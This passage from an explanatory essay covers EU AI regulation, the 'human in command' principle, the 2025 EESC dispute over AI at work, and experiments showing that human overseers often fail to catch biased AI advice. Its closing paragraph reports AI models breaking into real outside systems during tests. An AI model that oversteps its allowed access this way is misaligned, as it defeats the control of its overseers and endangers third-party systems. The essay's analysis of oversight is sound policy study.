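By the summer of 2025 the dispute had moved to a code of practice, a voluntary document that shows developers how to meet these duties. ALLAI's *Open Letter* reports that Muller co-signed a letter asking Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to resist last-minute pressure to weaken or stop the code. Muller rejected the claim that regulation stifles innovation. To her, a developer who says he cannot build AI within the rules is like a carmaker who says he cannot build a car that must have brakes.

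Industry's case is more specific than her comparison suggests. A company can accept the need for safety rules and still object to proving under two separate laws that its product is safe. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE warned in *AI Act delay is not enough* (February 2026) that Europe risked locking "unresolved flaws" into the law for years. It wanted a quick postponement and then a separate review of the Act's structure, and it presented this as a matter of industrial competitiveness.

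The few available figures do not settle the matter. In its reply to the EESC, the European Commission estimated that the requirements would cost a developer €6,000 to €7,000, or 4% to 5% of the average cost of an AI system. That seems bearable, but the estimate leaves out most of the cost of human oversight, which falls on users. It also covers only the 2021 proposal, to which lawmakers later added duties for general-purpose models.

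Muller also argued that AI had never operated in a lawless world, since discrimination, for example, was already illegal. Industry could reply that enforcing the existing laws would have been enough, but Muller said the EU spelled them out for AI because some parties had long ignored them. That is a fair reason for clearer rules, though companies that ignored the old ones may ignore the new ones unless somebody enforces them.

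### Influence on the final text

Several of the EESC's requests reached the Act, but this does not show that the EESC or ALLAI put them there. The committee described its demands on biometrics as broadly in line with a June 2021 call from the EU's data protection authorities, made three months before the committee voted. *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, also called for outside assessment of high-risk systems, as well as collective legal action for consumers. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, put stronger prohibitions first among its requests in its *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

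Muller drew her red lines in 2020, so she was not simply repeating what these organisations said in 2021. In ALLAI's *It's Human Rights Day*, she dates the first presentation of her Council of Europe report to March 2020. EDRi published its own paper calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance that May, so several people were evidently reaching similar conclusions at about the same time.

In her statement to the Bundestag, Muller wrote that the Council had partly taken up ALLAI's proposal for a wider ban on manipulation. The Commission had wanted to ban subliminal techniques only where they caused physical or psychological harm. The adopted Article 5 also covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, and any "significant harm". It does not mention harm to democracy, which the EESC had wanted to include. An amendment that copied ALLAI's wording, or a negotiator's account of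 where the change came from, would be better evidence of ALLAI's influence than the resemblance between its proposal and the law.

Lawmakers did not grant the request most closely tied to human in command, which was to reserve decisions to people. Requests that many others shared were generally more successful, but lawmakers did not require outside assessment of every high-risk system, which both BEUC and the EESC wanted.

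### Duties in force and duties postponed

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the law firm Garrigues' summary, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, it postpones the duties for Annex III systems, such as those used in employment and education, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028.

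The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists eight original bans that have been in force since February 2025, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work and in education. The Omnibus added a ninth, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Duties for developers of new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

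Until December 2027, a company can sell software that ranks job applicants without meeting the Act's requirement for human oversight, although data protection and equality laws still apply. The delay may also have a lasting effect, because if the exemption for older systems runs to the new date, suppliers have 16 more months to release products that, outside the public sector, need not comply until their design changes significantly. The EESC warned of this in 2021, when it asked that the Act cover older systems so that deployers would not rush systems into use to avoid the requirements.

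## The 2025 dispute over AI at work and the evidence on human oversight

On 22 January 2025 the EESC adopted an opinion on AI at work by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions. Only three members had voted against each of its 2017 and 2021 opinions on AI. In 2025 the Employers' Group proposed replacing the entire text and cited "human in command" in arguing that Europe needed no new law.

The committee merged two proposals to form the opinion, which it titled "Pro-worker AI". According to the EESC's *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025), the record of the debate, the Workers' Group had suggested an opinion on how trade unions could prevent or reduce AI's negative effects on work. The Polish government, which held the Council presidency at the time of the vote, had asked for one on AI's potential as well as its risks. Employers complained in the debate that the opinion was too fearful,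 which is not surprising because the Workers' Group's proposal focused on AI's negative effects.

### The case for new legislation

The rapporteur, Franca Salis-Madinier of the Workers' Group, had held two workshops and consulted about 40 experts. She told the plenary that how companies will use AI is not predetermined, so workers can help shape it. The risks she mentioned included machines that hire and fire people without supervision, and an Amazon recruitment algorithm that had systematically excluded women.

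In the EESC's *Pro-worker AI*, a summary of the opinion, the committee calls for a new EU law to strengthen social dialogue, meaning talks between employers and workers' representatives, when companies introduce AI. The law should, among other things:

- extend to all workers the rules on algorithmic management in the Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law for people who work through platforms such as delivery apps
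- strengthen the duty to inform and consult staff when an employer introduces a high-risk system
- give workers' representatives access to the employer's data protection assessments
- require providers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before anyone uses a high-risk system

Algorithmic management is software that does part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting shifts or rating performance. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that existing rules leave gaps. The Platform Work Directive covers only platforms. The AI Act does not cover software outside its definition of AI. A system can also comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets.

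A warehouse program might raise a picker's hourly target by 2% after every week in which she meets it. If she starts at 100 items an hour and keeps up, her target after ten weeks is 122. Engineers wrote the rule, so the program infers nothing and is probably not AI under the Act. The company may handle her data properly, and she does not work for a platform. Her manager's power to switch the program off does not help her either.

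Giulia Barbucci told the plenary that a uniform legal framework would give clear guarantees to companies as well as workers, another union argument that might appeal to employers.

### The employers' counter-opinion

Twenty-two members tabled the counter-opinion, which lost by 112 votes to 136, with 11 abstentions. The EESC appended it to the adopted text because it had won more than a quarter of the votes. The employers agree that AI "must always follow the human in command principle". They add that EU legislation on AI already follows this principle, and that existing law as a whole is "comprehensive and sufficient".

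They have a reasonable answer to the warehouse example. A 1989 directive on safety at work requires employers to assess risks to workers' health, whether or not software causes them. A 2002 directive requires them to inform and consult staff about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. The picker's employer would therefore have to consider whether the rising target could injure her, and would probably have to discuss the program with her representatives. If software does count as AI, the AI Act classes its use in recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task assignment and monitoring as high-risk.

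The employers also objected to the timing. None of the AI Act's duties for companies applied yet in January 2025, so nobody could know how well they would work. The employers thought that changing the rules before companies had tried them would discourage investment. They particularly opposed using the Platform Work Directive as a blueprint, because it was written for businesses that run on algorithms, such as delivery apps, which have little in common with a bakery that buys a program to plan its shifts.

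The counter-opinion cites an OECD survey to show what Europe could lose. About 80% of AI users in finance and manufacturing said AI had improved their performance, while 8% said it had made it worse. AI users were also far more likely to report better working conditions than worse ones. This is good evidence against treating AI at work as mainly a threat, but weaker evidence about the systems the unions had in mind, since the average result for many kinds of AI can look good even if a few are harmful. Aloisi and De Stefano cite research by Eurofound, an EU agency, that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with more strain and exhaustion. This does not prove that the monitoring was the cause, because companies may monitor most closely where the work was already hard.

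Mira-Maria Danisman, one of the counter-opinion's signatories, pointed out that there was little data on how much European workplaces, especially small ones, used AI. Aloisi and De Stefano report a later EU survey, published in October 2026, in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps" said they used AI or algorithmic management. The figure shows that these systems are common but does not measure how often they harm anyone.

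The claim that existing law suffices is the weakest part of the employers' case. The counter-opinion counts 116 pieces of legislation, but that figure covers the EU's whole digital agenda, and only six of the laws it describes deal directly with people at work. One of these, the Platform Work Directive, would protect warehouse pickers only if lawmakers extended it, which the employers did not want. The counter-opinion also says that data protection law prohibits fully automated decisions in employment, but does not mention the exceptions. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems at work now start only in December 2027, so until then less of the law can be enforced than the employers described.

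### Who is in command at work

Both sides could sincerely endorse "human in command" because it rules out letting software dismiss workers with no human able to intervene, which nobody in the debate wanted. They disagreed about arrangements that the principle allows.

A hospital might want software to draw up its nurses' rotas. The management could test the product, decide to buy it and keep the power to switch it off. It could instead negotiate with the nurses' union over whether to buy the software and how many night shifts in a row the software may assign. Or legislators could limit night shifts at every hospital in the country. People are in command in all three cases, but only negotiation gives the nurses themselves a say. Nurses at a hospital without a union would need legislation to protect them.

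The employers wanted the Commission to "allow companies to develop responsible and ethical approaches" within current law, which leaves management mostly in command. Lucie Studničná, president of the Workers' Group, spoke of "a human-in-control approach that prioritizes worker autonomy" at a conference reported by CEC European Managers. *The EU needs a Dedicated Directive on Algorithmic Management and AI*, from Europe's main trade union confederation, ETUC, likewise ties human control to a role for unions in introducing and managing these systems. The unions can point to Muller's 2017 opinion, which called for workers to help develop AI and keep enough autonomy, though it did not say that only a new law could achieve this.

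The EESC divided over the same issue again in March 2026, when it debated another opinion on AI and working conditions. The draft again supported extending the principles of the Platform Work Directive. Eleven members, five of whom had signed the 2025 counter-opinion, tabled an amendment to replace that support with a sentence stressing "the importance of the human in command principle". The EESC's *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026) records that the amendment failed by 99 votes to 128, with 11 abstentions. A similar amendment that also called for full enforcement of data protection law and the AI Act was rejected as well.

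The proposed change would have replaced support for specific legal protections with a principle that the employers considered part of existing law. A nurse who disputes her rota can take her employer to court over a right to human review, but a general statement that humans are in command gives her very little basis for a claim. The majority objected to having the principle instead of the rules, but not to human control itself, which the EESC also stresses in its account of the adopted text.

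Part of the disagreement is factual and could be investigated. Sophia Reisecker, who spoke against the counter-opinion in 2025, asked for a review of how existing rules affect workers. For each practice, such as rising targets, constant monitoring or automatic warnings, lawyers could check whether workers have a remedy they can realistically use. This would show where the gaps are, but it would not settle how much say workers should have over a system that breaks no rule.

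The day after the 2025 vote, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for jobs, told the EESC she would push for new legislation, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence at work* reports. Her instructions from the Commission's president already mentioned such an initiative, so the EESC may not have prompted this. In December 2025 the European Parliament also called for new rules, but according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’*, the centre-right EPP group had the word "legislative" deleted from the request. As of 30 November 2026, Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt a Quality Jobs Act in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management.

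### Conditions for the workers who oversee AI

Both sides count on somebody at work being able to overrule the software. In its 2021 opinion on the AI Act, the EESC said that for this to work in practice, workers assigned to oversee AI need training and employers must not punish them for overruling it.

The ban on punishment matters because overruling a machine is risky for an employee. Suppose a bank clerk approves a loan that the software advised against, and the customer stops paying. Her manager will ask why she ignored the system. If she had followed its advice and turned away a reliable customer, probably nobody would have found out, so agreeing with the software is safer for her, whatever she thinks of the applicant.

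Lawmakers granted the training in Article 26 of the AI Act, but the Act does not expressly protect overseers from punishment. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive protects people who oversee a platform's automated decisions from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. The employers did not want lawmakers to copy the chapter containing this article, so the clerk's protection depends on the choice of legal instrument.

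Even a well-protected overseer needs enough time to review each case. An employer who expects 200 files in an eight-hour day allows 2.4 minutes for each, so a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on one doubtful case uses up the time for about eight. Such a workload can prevent her from overruling the software even if she wouldn't be punished for it.

### Experiments on human oversight

A more basic objection is that people may be poor overseers even when employers treat them well. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made the best-known version of this argument in 2022. He argued that people often cannot do what oversight rules expect of them, and that such rules can therefore make flawed systems look acceptable.

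The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested human oversight in an experiment with more than 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who worked in human resources or banking. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system, which the researchers had programmed to be fair for some participants and discriminatory for others. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues followed the experiment with interviews and workshops, as they report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

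Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Participants did not simply obey the machine, but they rejected fair advice as often as biased advice, so their oversight was no use as a check on bias.

Human oversight did not prevent discrimination when participants used the discriminatory system. Decisions showed less gender bias with the fair system, though participants' own prejudices still influenced them. In the interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override. This suggests that the EESC's condition, though sensible, is not enough, because a reviewer who is free to overrule the system may still not consider unfairness her responsibility.

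A laboratory experiment at the University of Washington, reported in the human resources magazine HCAMag as *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, gave a similar result. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names or memberships signalled their race. Participants chose once without advice, and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. As the headline indicates, their choices mirrored the bias in the advice.

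Deferring to the machine was understandable in that experiment, because four equally good candidates were competing for three places and no single choice was clearly wrong. The discrimination appears only across many choices, so a recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time can hardly detect it. A supervisor with a year's figures might notice that the system keeps leaving out the same group. For this kind of error, a human on the loop may work better than a human in the loop, although this leaves more individual decisions to the machine.

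Oversight sometimes works. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine mention operators who stepped in when a self-driving car was getting into danger, and child welfare staff who corrected mistaken advice from an algorithm. But in their experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

In the successful cases, people seem to have had their own evidence to check the machine's output against. A driver can see the road, and a social worker may know things about a family that are not in the data. A recruiter who rejects an applicant on a computer's advice usually has only the same CV the computer used and never learns how well that person would have done the job. If this explanation is right, giving overseers independent information and telling them how earlier decisions turned out will help more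 than explaining the algorithm.

### Deciding not to use AI

Supporters of human in command can reply that the principle also covers the choice of whether to use AI at all, so it never depended entirely on overseers. If experiments show that reviewers cannot catch a system's bias, an employer can choose a fairer system, limit AI to simpler tasks or not use it.

The reply is good in principle, and the Joint Research Centre's results support it. Replacing the biased system with the fair one reduced gender bias, while putting a person in charge of the biased one did not prevent discrimination. The results also give some support to the employers' claim, in their counter-opinion, that AI can make hiring fairer, since doing without AI would not have removed the participants' own prejudices.

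This reply is less reassuring in practice, because an employer can only reject a system for poor oversight if somebody has tested the oversight, preferably with the staff who will do the job and with errors planted among the recommendations. The employer also saves money on every application that software sorts, while most of the harm falls on the people the software wrongly rejects. A company can therefore exercise command carefully, see disappointing test results and still keep the system. The two sides of the EESC were arguing about whether anyone else could stop it.

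In the EESC's 2017 press release, Muller also demanded that people retain control over machines "at all times", which sounds very ambitious after the events of 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic acknowledged that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. If leading developers could not keep their agents inside a test, an ordinary employer cannot promise control at all times, so it has to decide beforehand whether to run an agent and what the agent can access.
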